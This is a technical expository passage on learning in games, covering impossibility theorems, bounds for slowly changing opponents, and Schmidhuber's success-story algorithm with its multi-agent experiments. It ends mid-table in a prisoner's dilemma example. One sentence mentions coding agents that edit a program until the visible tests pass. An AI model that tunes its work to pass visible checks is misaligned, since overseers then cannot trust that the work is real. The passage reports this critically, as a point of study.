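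One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 differently from player 3, and player 3 differently from player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose with probability 0.5. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. The equilibrium moves to a point where player 1 uses a probability y close to 0.5 and the others still use 0.5.
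2. If the rule converges in the changed game, player 1 must stay still at this new point.
3. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed and it doesn't know player 3's, so it must also stay still at the same point in the original game.
4. In the original game, therefore, nothing pulls player 1 back when it alone moves slightly away from 0.5. The same is true of the other two players.
5. For the equilibrium to be stable, small deviations must die out in every direction. Mathematically, this requires the three self-corrections to have a negative sum, but all three are zero.

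The theorem applies to smooth rules in continuous time, in which the players respond only to current strategies. It requires deviations near equilibrium to die out at an exponential rate, and it requires the rule to work for a neighbourhood of similar games. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Rules that use randomness and memory also fall outside the theorem. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, if the game has one. They describe the successful procedures as a search, and their result concerns where play ends up, not how long it takes.

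Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, removed the restriction on what players know. Their theorem covers every deterministic rule that continuously maps the current strategies to the next ones, even if the rule uses all the players' payoffs. They considered a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. No such rule can keep these equilibria fixed and bring every starting point smoothly to the loop. Doing so would shrink a solid space onto a ring, which is topologically impossible because only the ring has a hole.

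The theorem rules out convergence only in a demanding sense, in which every equilibrium is a resting point and a single measure of progress falls everywhere else and is constant along the loop. The abstract goes further than this supports, concluding that any rule must have starting points that do not end up at an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) gives a trivial counterexample, in which the players move straight towards one chosen equilibrium from wherever they are. This rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. The theorem does not rule it out, because in the looped game players who start at any other equilibrium leave it.

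The looped game is also rare. Its equilibria form a continuum because of coincidences among the payoffs, and almost any small change to the payoffs would remove those coincidences. For games without them, rules that converge in the demanding sense do exist. However, Milionis and colleagues also prove that no rule of their kind converges, in the same demanding sense, to approximate equilibria in a whole family of games near the looped one, and these games are not rare. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their method works when that amount is at most about 0.09.

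Biggar and colleagues think the real obstacle is computation. To move straight towards an equilibrium, the players must first find it, and computer scientists believe no efficient method can find equilibria in general. In their 2026 paper, Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule whose individual steps are easy to compute converges in all games, even if it may take exponentially many steps. They prove this for two families of rules, under standard assumptions of complexity theory. They also show that a large class of familiar proof techniques is unlikely to settle the general conjecture. It remains open, though nobody has found such a rule in more than seventy years of proposals.

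### Opponents that change slowly

These negative results apply when opponents can behave in any way, or when a rule must work in every game. Many real learners change only gradually, and a limit on how fast they change can restore useful guarantees.

A rabbit using multiplicative weights with step size η can change its probability of hiding on the left by at most η/4 a night. A fox that plays the best response to the rabbit's probability from the previous night therefore loses at most η/2 a night compared with a fox that knows the current night's probability in advance. For the step size of 0.024, this is about 0.012. This standard, the best burrow on each night, is much harder to meet than the best single burrow over the whole game. But it still holds the rabbit's path fixed, ignoring how different choices by the fox would have changed it.

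In games with states, past actions affect future payoffs through the state as well as through the opponent's memory. The opponent in the impossibility proof of Arora and colleagues is equivalent to a small game of this kind, in which the first action leads permanently to a good state or a bad one. The impossibility therefore carries over to games with states, since learning can't help a player stuck in the bad state. Even an opponent with limited memory can take many states to represent. To treat a rabbit that remembers 20 nights as part of a stationary environment, a fox needs one state for each possible history of its own searches over those nights, or 1,048,576 states.

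In *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, Malenfant (2026) asks how long what an agent has learned stays useful while its peers keep learning. Each episode starts afresh, and the peers change their policies only between episodes, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process within each episode. Malenfant studies a pattern of steps that appears in most successful episodes, such as finding a key and then opening a door.

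Suppose that an episode has at most H − 1 transitions, that the agent succeeds with probability p_0 at the start, and that the peer's action probabilities change by at most d between episodes. (The measure of change is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions.) Let m be the share of successful episodes that the pattern can lose before it stops being useful. Malenfant proves that the pattern remains useful for at least the following number of episodes, rounded down:

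$$E^*=\frac{m\,p_0}{d\,(H-1)}$$

After E episodes of learning, the peer's policy has changed by at most Ed. This change can affect the outcome at each of the H − 1 transitions, so the probability of any set of episodes has shifted by at most Ed(H − 1). The pattern's share is measured only among successful episodes, so the shift is divided by their probability p_0, which makes it larger. Setting the result equal to m gives the formula.

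For example, suppose a pattern appears in 95 per cent of successful episodes and remains useful down to 80 per cent, so m is 0.15. The agent succeeds half the time, and an episode has 20 transitions. The pattern is then safe for 37 episodes if the peer changes by at most 0.0001 per episode, but for only three if the peer learns ten times as fast. The guarantee is conservative because it covers the case where every small change in the peer works against the pattern. For a peer that does keep moving in a harmful direction, Malenfant proves an upper limit on the pattern's lifetime that is also proportional to 1/d when d is proportional to the learning rate.

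The theorem bounds how long a pattern lasts, not regret. A pattern may still appear in every successful episode after the agent's way of carrying it out has stopped working, so the agent's reward can collapse without any change in the pattern. To derive a reward guarantee from the pattern's survival, Malenfant has to assume that the agent can still execute it. The theorem also holds the agent's policy fixed when the pattern is tested, so any change must come from the peer. It does not cover a peer that learns during an episode or remembers previous ones, unless the state includes that memory.

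In a small two-player corridor game, the exact lifetimes were almost perfectly inversely proportional to the learning rate, as the theory predicts. The evidence from peers that learned from sampled experience is weaker. In eight pairings in a foraging game, a recent decline in the pattern's share predicted later failures with an old partner better than a decline in reward did. But Malenfant chose this predictor after seeing the data, and the predictor specified in advance did worse than the decline in reward. Two larger experiments, with 64 runs each, confirmed that the pattern's decline gives useful warning, but the changes in those experiments did not come from other learning agents.

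## Undoing changes that did not pay: the success-story algorithm

The guarantees for opponents that respond to the learner all assume something about the opponent, such as a short memory or a slow learning rate. In the mid-1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a method that needs no such assumption, because it concerns only the learner's own record. The learner keeps track of its policy changes and undoes those that were not followed by a higher average reward.

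The method grew out of a programme of "incremental self-improvement" that *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1995) introduced. A technical note of June 1995 named the method environment-independent reinforcement acceleration (EIRA). By 1997 Schmidhuber and his colleagues were calling the method the success-story algorithm (SSA). *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1999) built on the June 1995 note.

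### One life, with learning on the clock

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner with a single life, from time 0 to time T. Time is never reset, and everything the learner does takes time, including computing updates and trying out policies. The environment occasionally gives a reward, and R(t) is the total reward up to time t. The learner has no model of the environment, which need not be stationary or have the Markov property.

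At any time, the learner's goal is for its average reward over the rest of its life to exceed its current average. Computing the current average requires a starting time. An average over the last ten steps may reflect only luck, and an average over the whole life may include long periods that no longer matter. SSA uses the times of the policy changes it has not undone as starting times.

In this setting, even an exhaustive search of a short list of policies can fail to find the best one. A policy's value is what it earns over the rest of the learner's life, so a full test of one policy leaves no time to test another, as Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines*. Shorter tests would leave time for others, but testing one policy may change the value of the rest.

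Suppose the fox tests each burrow for 100 nights, starting on the left, and the rabbit responds to the first test as before, by reducing its probability of hiding on the left from 0.8 to 0.3. The fox makes about 80 catches on the left and then about 70 on the right, so it picks the left burrow, where it now catches the rabbit on 30 per cent of nights. The test results were accurate, but the first test changed the conditions it had measured. A robot that drains its battery or breaks a tool during a test has the same problem, even without an opponent.

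SSA therefore does not try to find the best policy. It checks whether reward has come faster since each change than it did before.

### Storing and undoing changes

The policy is a list of adjustable parts, usually probabilities. Any procedure that alters them counts as an action, whether it is a single random edit or a full run of Q-learning. The learner keeps a stack, a store from which it removes the newest item first, and proceeds as follows:

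1. It acts until it reaches a checkpoint, at time t with total reward R(t).
2. If the stack is empty, it goes to step 5. Otherwise it looks at the newest entry, from time t′, and the one below it, from time t″. If there is nothing below, it uses t″ = 0 and a reward of 0.
3. It computes its average reward per step since t′ and since t″.
4. If the average since t′ is higher, it goes to step 5. Otherwise it restores the parts of the policy saved in the newest entry, deletes that entry and returns to step 2.
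5. It stores t and R(t) as a new entry. Before it changes any part of the policy, it adds a copy of that part to the entry.

Changes made between two checkpoints share an entry, so the learner keeps or undoes them together. Undoing them restores only the policy and leaves the environment and the learner's other memory as they are.

If the entries left after a checkpoint's removals date from times t₁ to t_k, they satisfy the success-story criterion:

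$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2}<\dots<\frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

In words, the average reward since each surviving change exceeds the average since every earlier surviving change, and the average over the whole life.

Suppose a learner makes one change at time 100, when its total reward is 10, and another at time 200, when the total is 30.

| Average reward per step | At time 300, total 60 | At time 400, total 65 |
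|---|---|---|
| Over the whole life | 60/300 = 0.20 | 65/400 = 0.1625 |
| Since the first change | 50/200 = 0.25 | 55/300 ≈ 0.183 |
| Since the second change | 30/100 = 0.30 | 35/200 = 0.175 |

At time 300 the averages rise down the column, so both changes stay. At time 400 the average since the second change is lower than the average since the first, so the learner restores the policy it had before time 200. It then compares 0.183 with 0.1625 and keeps the first change. (The checkpoint at time 300 also leaves an entry. If the learner makes no change then, removing that entry at time 400 restores nothing.)

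### Why checking the top of the stack is enough

The learner stops at the first comparison that succeeds, but the criterion applies to the whole stack. The proof uses the pace between two times, which is the reward gained divided by the time elapsed.

The average since t″ is a weighted mean of the average from t″ to t′ and the average since t′. The average since t′ is therefore higher than the average since t″ exactly when it is higher than the average from t″ to t′. At time 400 in the example, the average was 0.175 since the second change and 0.20 between the two changes.

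We will prove by induction that, after every checkpoint, the paces between neighbouring stack entries increase from bottom to top, counting time 0 as the bottom entry.

- After the first checkpoint there is one entry and one pace, so there is nothing to compare.
- Suppose the claim holds after some checkpoint. At the next one, the learner removes entries only from the top, which leaves the order of the remaining paces intact. It stops when the stack is empty or when the pace since the top entry exceeds the pace just below that entry. Then it adds the new entry, and the pace leading up to the new entry is the one that has just passed the test. The claim therefore still holds.

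At time t, the average since any entry is a weighted mean of all the paces above that entry. Moving up one entry drops the lowest of these paces, so the mean rises, as the criterion requires.

The proof works for any sequence of rewards because it doesn't use states, probabilities or the effects of the policy. SSA therefore needs no assumption about the environment. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that the changes caused the higher averages.

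Each checkpoint can be drawn as a peg on a graph of total reward against time, with one more peg at the origin. If a string is pulled tight underneath the pegs from the first to the last, the changes that survive are those made at the pegs where the string bends. A string can be drawn this way for any graph, even if the learner's policy has no effect on its reward.

### Success stories made of luck

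Suppose that the reward between one checkpoint and the next is a random amount that the policy cannot influence, and that the checkpoints are equally spaced. The average number of changes that survive after n checkpoints is then

$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$$

After 1,000 checkpoints this is about 6.5, so a learner would typically have six or seven changes on record, each followed by a higher average reward, even though none of them had any effect. The changes that remain tend to come from near the beginning and the end of the learner's life.

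Schmidhuber and colleagues state that nothing can justify a permanent policy change in a random environment, but an unjustified change can still survive there permanently. For example, a learner might earn 0.5 per step on average whatever it does, but have bad luck and earn only 30 in its first 100 steps. If it then makes a useless change, its average since the change will soon settle near 0.5, well above the earlier 0.30, so the change will probably stay on the stack for the rest of the learner's life.

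The learner's life never repeats, so it cannot make the same change several times from the same starting point and compare the results. Schmidhuber and colleagues describe the reward per time since a change as a single training example. They call the belief that surviving changes will remain useful a generalisation assumption, which lasts only until the next checkpoint. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) finds the same weakness in recent systems, such as coding agents that edit a program until the visible tests pass, because they also select changes to the learner on limited evidence.

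### What the guarantee does not cover

The criterion describes past performance, so a "success story" can include a long decline. In the worked example, the learner earned 10, 20 and 30 in its first three periods of 100 steps and only 5 in the fourth, yet the criterion held at time 400 once the learner had undone the second change. If the learner earned nothing after that, the first change would still survive every checkpoint before time 650.

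The criterion can also hold trivially. A learner that never changes its policy satisfies it at every checkpoint, as does one that undoes every change it makes. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge both cases. They answer that the learner should never let the probability of any instruction fall to zero, so that it keeps trying changes. If the environment allows changes that speed up reward in the long run, they argue, the learner "cannot help getting better". That seems too confident, because the criterion can also preserve changes that were merely lucky in their timing.

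SSA can also undo a good change because of bad timing. Suppose the second change in the example was a real improvement, but at time 300 an opponent adapted and made rewards scarcer for every policy. The learner's reward per step fell from 0.30 to 0.05. If the older policy would have earned only 0.02 under the new conditions, undoing the second change lowers the reward further. SSA cannot detect this, because it compares rewards from different times and never tests the two policies under the same conditions.

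This problem arose in an informal, undated reimplementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, which used a 5-by-5 maze whose goal moved every 200 episodes. Reward dropped each time the goal moved, and the strict criterion then made the learner undo one change after another, which could empty the whole stack. The implementation therefore exempted each change from testing for its first 200 steps. Over ten random seeds, the learner then reached the goal in 83 per cent of the late episodes of each task, compared with 70 per cent without SSA. But a learner that started from scratch for every task did so in all of these episodes. The tasks were easy to relearn, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

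A related problem affects changes that lower reward at first and raise it later. The learner holds a checkpoint before it opens each new entry, and it undoes any change that has not raised the pace by then, even if the benefit would have come after the checkpoint. Schmidhuber and colleagues say there is no good way to fix the timing in advance, since nobody knows how long rewards will be delayed. They therefore let the policy choose when to hold checkpoints, so the learner can learn how long to wait, but this also lets the policy delay the evaluation of its recent changes.

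The paper lists several other limits. SSA gives no estimate of how fast a learner will improve, and it gains little in simple mazes that satisfy the Markov property, where efficient methods already exist. It also makes little sense in an "unfriendly" environment, where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. The paper answers the objection that SSA does not guarantee steadily rising reward by arguing that no method can do so in every environment.

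The unfriendly environment proves the reply correct, but a guarantee can be informative without promising rising reward. A regret bound also holds in unfriendly environments, and it compares the learner with alternatives it did not choose, while SSA's criterion compares the learner only with its own past.

Schmidhuber later criticized SSA on different grounds in *Gödel Machines*, noting that it measures the usefulness of past changes but does not necessarily encourage provably optimal ones. His alternative, the Gödel machine, rewrites its own program only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. The proofs require axioms describing the machine's hardware, its rewards and whatever is known about its environment. This gives a stronger guarantee than SSA's, but it relies on the kind of knowledge that SSA was meant to do without.

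### Searching a maze with and without SSA

The 1997 paper tests SSA on a single agent in a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven possible goals. The agent could sense only whether the squares ahead and to its left and right were free, so many places looked the same. It had to find a short program that led from the start to each goal. Programs were built from nine instructions, such as "walk until the left side is free, then turn left".

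It looked for these programs with Levin search, which tests programs in order of how probable they are and how long they run. In each phase, a program gets running time in proportion to its probability, and the budget doubles with each phase. At the start, all instructions are equally likely, so short programs come first.

Schmidhuber and colleagues made the search adaptive. Whenever it found a goal, it raised the probability of each instruction in the successful program from P to P + γ(1 − P), where γ is a learning rate, and lowered the probabilities of the alternatives to match. With γ = 0.2 and nine equally likely instructions, one success raises an instruction's probability from 0.11 to 0.29. This speeds up the search for similar programs but slows it for different ones. SSA treated each adjustment as a policy change and kept or undid it according to the rewards that followed.

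Each run had 40 rounds. The agent had to find goals 1 to 4 in each of the first ten rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers added a more distant goal. The reward for finding a goal was 1 divided by the length of the path. The researchers either carried the probabilities over when they added a goal or reset them to equal values. The table gives the number of steps in thousands.

| Method | All 40 rounds | The 4 rounds with a new set of goals | The last round with each set |
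|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, carried over | 1,820 | 980 | 29.7 |
| Adaptive search with SSA, carried over | 873 | 671 | 9.9 |
| Adaptive search, reset | 1,670 | 1,600 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive search with SSA, reset | 1,050 | 984 | 6.2 |

Without any adaptation, Levin search needed 39.4 million steps for just the four rounds with new goals. Most of the reduction in steps therefore came from adapting the probabilities, but SSA roughly halved the remaining steps when the agent carried the probabilities over. By the end of that run, the agent had kept 63 changes to its probability distributions, compared with 996 without SSA.

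One episode shows how undoing changes helped. After finding goal 5, the agent strongly favoured the simplest program that reached it, which was a poor starting point for goal 6. As time passed without enough new reward, the average reward since the latest changes fell, so SSA undid some of them. This made the instruction for repeating part of a program more likely again, which the solution for goal 6 needed. The agent benefited because SSA judged the changes by how long goal 6 was taking, even though they had been useful for goal 5.

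SSA also made the agent less sensitive to its learning rate. The researchers tried rates from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. With SSA, the agent solved all the tasks at every rate. Without SSA, an agent that carried its probabilities over succeeded only at small rates. The table shows each method at its best learning rate, so SSA's advantage might be larger when the rate has to be chosen in advance.

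However, the paper gives no measure of variation between runs. The agent that used SSA and carried over its probabilities also ended with slower searches than the one that reset them, which suggests that old experience was still interfering. The researchers also returned the agent to the start before testing each program, so testing one program could not make the maze harder for the next, the problem that had motivated the method. The experiment shows that SSA can protect a learner from becoming too biased toward earlier tasks, but it provides little evidence about environments that respond to the learner.

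### Policies that change how they change

In the maze, a fixed formula produced the policy changes. Schmidhuber's larger aim was a self-modifying policy, which *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* defines as one that contains the modifiable parts of its own learning algorithm. Such a policy can change how it later changes itself. SSA tests these changes by crediting each one with all the reward that follows, including reward from later changes it made possible.

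Schmidhuber and colleagues tested a self-modifying learner on a sequence of arithmetic problems. Its policy held probabilities for the contents of 50 program cells. Of the seven instructions, four did arithmetic or moved numbers, one jumped back to the beginning, and one raised a chosen probability in the policy by 15 per cent. The last ended a series of such changes and set the time of the next checkpoint. All the probabilities started equal, so at first the learner changed itself at random.

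The learner had to compute x + y, then x + y − z, and finally the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. It received a reward of 1 for an answer within 0.0001 of the correct one and 0 otherwise. The harder problems were added gradually as its reward improved.

After about 100 million trials, the learner solved the last problem almost perfectly. Its most likely program subtracted twice, multiplied the result by itself three times and jumped back to the start. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many. The learner made roughly 500,000 changes to its policy, of which about 200 remained.

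The comparison with random search overstates what SSA contributed. The learner met the problems in order of difficulty, and each of the last two needed only one more multiplication than the problem before it, whereas random search had to find the whole program at once. The paper reports no run on these problems without SSA, and none that started with the hardest problem.

The evidence that the learner had learned how to learn is also indirect. The learner used the self-changing instruction much more often soon after it started than near the end, when little was left to improve. Schmidhuber and colleagues call it "quite difficult" to determine how far the system used self-modification to improve the way it modified itself. The same paper mentions experiments with several such learners in one environment, where each learner's rewards also depend on the changes the others make.

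### Later use

Fourteen years after the maze experiment, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) described SSA as a simple and general method "waiting to be re-discovered". Few researchers have taken it up. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls SSA a promising early example but says that nobody had yet scaled self-modifying policies to modern deep networks.

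*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, a manuscript from March 2019, gives one of the few comparisons with a modern learner. The agents lived in mazes of 13 by 13 squares for 80 million steps and received no signal that an attempt had ended. In the difficult mazes, a plain self-modifying policy with SSA ended up collecting reward at about 2 per cent of the best possible rate. A deep recurrent Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network with memory, reached about 40 per cent.

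The best results came from a combination in which the self-modifying policy could choose when to follow the network. This agent reached 40 to 50 per cent of the best rate. Its lifetime average was not significantly better than the network's alone, but it got stuck significantly less often when the starting position varied. Unlike Schmidhuber's original setting, this one did not count computation as time, which favours agents that train large networks.

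The manuscript also confirms some of SSA's weaknesses. Surviving changes clustered near the start and end of the agents' lives. The manuscript attributes the early cluster to easy improvements and the late one to changes that SSA had tested only a few times. Random rewards would produce both clusters, so their timing alone is not evidence of learning. The manuscript suggests that small harmful changes survived because they shared a stack entry with very useful ones, and it notes that the stack can in principle grow without limit.

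More recent self-improving systems often test a change again rather than rely on a single observation. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) wrote many edits to its own neural network but kept only one, and it accepted an edit only after a separate confirmation run on 256 tasks. A second test makes an agent less likely to keep an edit that did well by chance, but it requires tasks that the agent can repeat under similar conditions. A learner has no such tasks if the other agents around it keep changing.

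## Several agents using the success-story algorithm in one world

The success-story algorithm (SSA) does not require an agent to repeat a task under the same conditions, so an agent can keep using it while the agents around it are learning. In 1996 Schmidhuber proposed that several agents in one world each run the algorithm on their own rewards. He and Jieyu Zhao tried this with agents that had to help each other and with agents that chased each other.

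### One criterion for each agent

The single-agent proof also covers several agents. Each agent i has its own total reward R_i(t), stack and checkpoints, so its success-story criterion involves only R_i and the dates of its surviving changes. The proof works for any sequence of rewards, including one that other learners help to produce, so every agent using SSA satisfies its own criterion after each of its checkpoints. This holds even if the other agents have different designs or don't use SSA.

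Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee in the same situation, but SSA's guarantee still holds because it is much weaker. The criterion implies nothing about the other agents' rewards or about how well agent i's policy suits what the others are doing now.

Undoing a change also becomes less reliable. In a stationary world, a learner that restores an old policy can often expect results like the old ones, but other learners may have changed their behavior since that policy was last used. Suppose an agent used to wait at a door for its partner to open it, then learned to open the door itself, and later undoes that change. If the partner has meanwhile stopped opening the door, the agent will wait while the door stays closed.

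### Does a shared reward enforce cooperation?

Schmidhuber claimed that if all the agents receive the same reward, the method enforces cooperation. A shared reward does prevent any agent from gaining at another's expense, but the agents still have to find out which changes help, and the reward reflects all their changes at once.

Suppose two agents together receive a reward of 0.10 per step. Between the same two checkpoints, agent A makes a change that lowers this reward by 0.02 and agent B makes one that raises it by 0.10. The reward rises to 0.18, so both agents keep their changes, although it would be 0.20 without A's. If A's change had instead raised the reward by 0.05 and B's had lowered it by 0.08, the reward would have fallen to 0.07 and A would have undone a good change.

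An agent can even keep every change it makes without contributing anything, if its partner continues to improve so that the shared reward per step rises from each checkpoint to the next.

Running the algorithm for longer doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence for a policy change. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes the method as justifying policy changes through "growing statistical evidence" of faster reward. The record of a surviving change gets longer, but if the partners keep changing, the later part of that record is evidence about different partners.

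The question of how to reward the members of a group is a research subject in itself. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, survey the design of large systems of reinforcement learners that have little or no central control and a single "world utility", a function that rates possible histories of the whole system. One way to isolate an agent's contribution is to compare the group's reward G with what the group would have earned if that agent alone had kept its old policy:

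$$D_i = G(\pi_i^{\text{new}},\pi_{-i}) - G(\pi_i^{\text{old}},\pi_{-i})$$

In the first example, D is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02 for agent A and 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 for agent B, which are the true effects. But the second term describes a case that didn't happen. A designer with a simulator can run both cases, whereas an agent with a single life would need a good model of its world and its partners to estimate it.

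Cooperation can also require several agents to change together. Suppose two agents each choose a left or a right lever. They earn 0.5 per step if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If they start on the left and one switches alone, the reward falls to zero and that agent switches back at its next checkpoint. To reach the better outcome, both must switch in the same interval between checkpoints. If each has a 5 per cent chance of trying the switch in any interval, this happens about once in 400 intervals. If five agents had to switch together, it would happen about once in 3.2 million. Longer intervals would give the others more time to follow, but the group would earn nothing while it waited.

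A shared reward allows SSA to keep cooperative behaviour once the agents have found it. Saying that SSA "enforces" cooperation is too strong, because the method doesn't ensure that the agents find such behaviour, and they can satisfy the success-story criterion without it.

### A network in which every connection is an agent

Schmidhuber's 1996 illustration took the idea of many agents to an extreme by making each agent a single connection in a recurrent neural network. Such an agent has very little to learn, because its policy can be a single number, the connection's weight.

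Schmidhuber used the same kind of network in *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (1999), which presents SSA as a foundation for multi-agent learning.

Even if such a network learns, its connections need not be learning as separate agents. An SSA learner stores an entry at every checkpoint, so if all the connections share the same reward and checkpoints, their stacks contain the same dates and totals. Every comparison then has the same result for all of them, so they keep or undo their changes together. They are equivalent to one SSA learner whose policy is the complete list of weights.

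If each connection instead stores entries only when its own weight changes, the stacks differ, but each connection's effect is still hard to detect. In a network of 100 connections, each with a 5 per cent chance of a new weight in every interval, a connection changes on average once in 20 intervals. In that time the other 99 connections make about 99 changes in total, all of which affect the average reward used to evaluate the one connection's change. Only about 3 per cent of intervals contain exactly one change.

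A network with one shared reward is also an easy test of learning alongside other learners, because all the connections benefit from the same improvements and none gains by exploiting or evading another.

### Two agents with two keys

In a harder experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues gave two agents separate bodies and slightly different interests. Their world measured 600 by 500 pixels and contained obstacles, two keys and two doors. Agent A had to find its key and open a door for agent B. Agent B then had to go through, find the second key and open the second door, which blocked the way to the goal. Each agent could see only what lay within 50 pixels in front of it, and only when it chose to look.

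The agents received a reward only when one of them touched the goal. That agent received 5 and the other received 3. Both had self-modifying policies.

At first the agents reached the goal about once in 300,000 program cycles. Within 130,000 trials, or a billion cycles, the average trial became 60 times shorter, which implies a length of about 5,000 cycles. This figure is a mean over four simulations. Several variants of Q-learning failed to solve the task.

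The unequal rewards introduced some competition, but speed mattered more. An agent that receives 3 every 5,000 cycles gets as much per cycle as one that receives 5 every 8,333 cycles. An agent can therefore get more reward per cycle by helping a fast partner score than by scoring itself after a much longer trial. The task also required cooperation, since neither agent could reach the goal until both had done their part. The experiment shows that SSA agents can learn to cooperate when they have no other way to get reward. It is weaker evidence about tasks in which one agent can do the work while the other collects the reward.

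### What two opponents can both keep

A short calculation shows that two agents can both have a success story even when one's gain is the other's loss, provided that their surviving changes were made at different times.

Suppose the rewards of A and B add up to c in every step. Let a(s) be A's average reward per step since time s, so B's average since s is c − a(s). If both agents keep a change from time s, the criterion requires each of them to have earned more since then than over its whole life:

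$$a(s)>a(0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c-a(s)>c-a(0)$$

The second condition means that a(s) < a(0), which contradicts the first. Two opponents in a constant-sum game can therefore never both keep changes made at the same moment. By the same inequality, whenever B keeps a change, A's average reward since that change is below its lifetime average.

Now suppose the fox is A, the rabbit is B, and the rabbit loses whatever the fox gains. The figures are expected rewards, invented for this example. Both animals have a checkpoint every ten steps.

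1. In steps 1 to 10, the fox searches left and the rabbit hides on the right, so the fox earns 0 per step.
2. At step 10, the fox switches to the right burrow and earns 1 per step.
3. At step 20, the rabbit begins to hide on the right with a probability of only 0.4, so the fox earns 0.4 per step.

| Average reward per step at step 30 | Fox | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole life | 14/30 ≈ 0.467 | −0.467 |
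| Since step 10 | 14/20 = 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Since step 20 | 4/10 = 0.40 | −0.40 |

The fox keeps its change from step 10 because 0.70 is more than 0.467. The rabbit keeps its change from step 20 because −0.40 is more than −0.467. Both criteria hold, and both changes helped the animal that made them.

The picture of pegs and string from the single-agent case shows why the dates must differ. On a graph of the fox's total reward against time, a string pulled tight underneath the pegs bends at the fox's surviving changes. The rabbit's total is the same graph upside down, so a string pulled tight over the top of the pegs bends at the rabbit's surviving changes. The two strings meet only at the ends, unless the whole graph is a straight line, in which case no change survives for either animal.

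Neither animal is playing well at step 30. The fox would catch the rabbit 60 per cent of the time if it went back to searching left, and the rabbit would never be caught if it always hid on the left, so they are not at the Nash equilibrium. Yet if neither changed anything again, both criteria would still hold at every later checkpoint. The fox's would hold because its lifetime average includes ten steps without a catch.

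The fox has not made global progress either, since always searching right is no better against all possible rabbits than always searching left. The rabbit's worst case has improved, because a fox can now catch it at most 60 per cent of the time instead of always. But the criterion would also have held for a rabbit whose change made it more vulnerable to other foxes.

### Three agents that chase each other

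Zhao and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Incremental Self-Improvement for Life-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the competitive case with three self-modifying agents. Each agent was both predator and prey. It received a reward of 1 for catching its prey and −1 when its own predator caught it. As all three learned, each agent's task became harder.

Schmidhuber and colleagues (1997) report that the stacks of all three agents tended to keep growing, which they attribute to better and better strategies of pursuit and evasion. They explain that each agent collects a lot of negative reward during its life and then finds changes that make its long-term reward less and less negative.

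If catches were the only source of reward, this explanation cannot be true of all three agents at once. Every catch adds 1 to one agent's total and takes 1 from another's, so the three totals always add up to zero and cannot all be negative. The averages since any date also add up to zero, so at most two agents can keep a change from the same date, while the third does worse. All three stacks can still grow if the surviving changes have different dates, as with the fox and the rabbit.

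Growing stacks are also weak evidence of better strategies. Even when rewards are pure luck, the average number of surviving changes rises from about four after 100 checkpoints to almost nine after 10,000, so the stacks of three agents that never improved would still grow slowly. Faster growth would be stronger evidence, but it could still come from agents that take turns exploiting each other's latest habits, as the Khepera predators and prey did.

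The 1997 summary gives no catch rates and reports no contests between early and late versions of the agents. Such contests would separate these possibilities, and SSA makes some of them easy to arrange because each stack entry saves the parts of the policy that the agent was about to change. After a run, an experimenter can copy an agent and undo its surviving changes from newest to oldest, recovering the policy it had before each one. These older versions could then face the same opponents as the final one.

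The stack would serve as an incomplete archive, created as a by-product of the learning method. It omits policies that the agent tried and undid, some of which may have failed only because an opponent changed at the wrong moment. It also doesn't preserve the rest of the agent's memory, so a recovered policy might not behave exactly as before.

### Agents with partly opposed interests

Two years later, in *Solving a complex prisoner's dilemma with self-modifying policies*, Zhao and Schmidhuber (1998) studied a game in which the players' interests are only partly opposed. In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does,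 but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

The players' payoffs don't add up to a constant, so both players can keep changes they made at the same time. If two players that have been defecting both begin to cooperate, each one's reward rises from 1 to 3 and both keep the change.

SSA can sometimes undo a defection as well. Suppose, for illustration, that both players hold a checkpoint every ten rounds and play as follows:

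| Rounds | Player A | Player B | Reward per round for A | Reward per round for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 11–20 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 21–30 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

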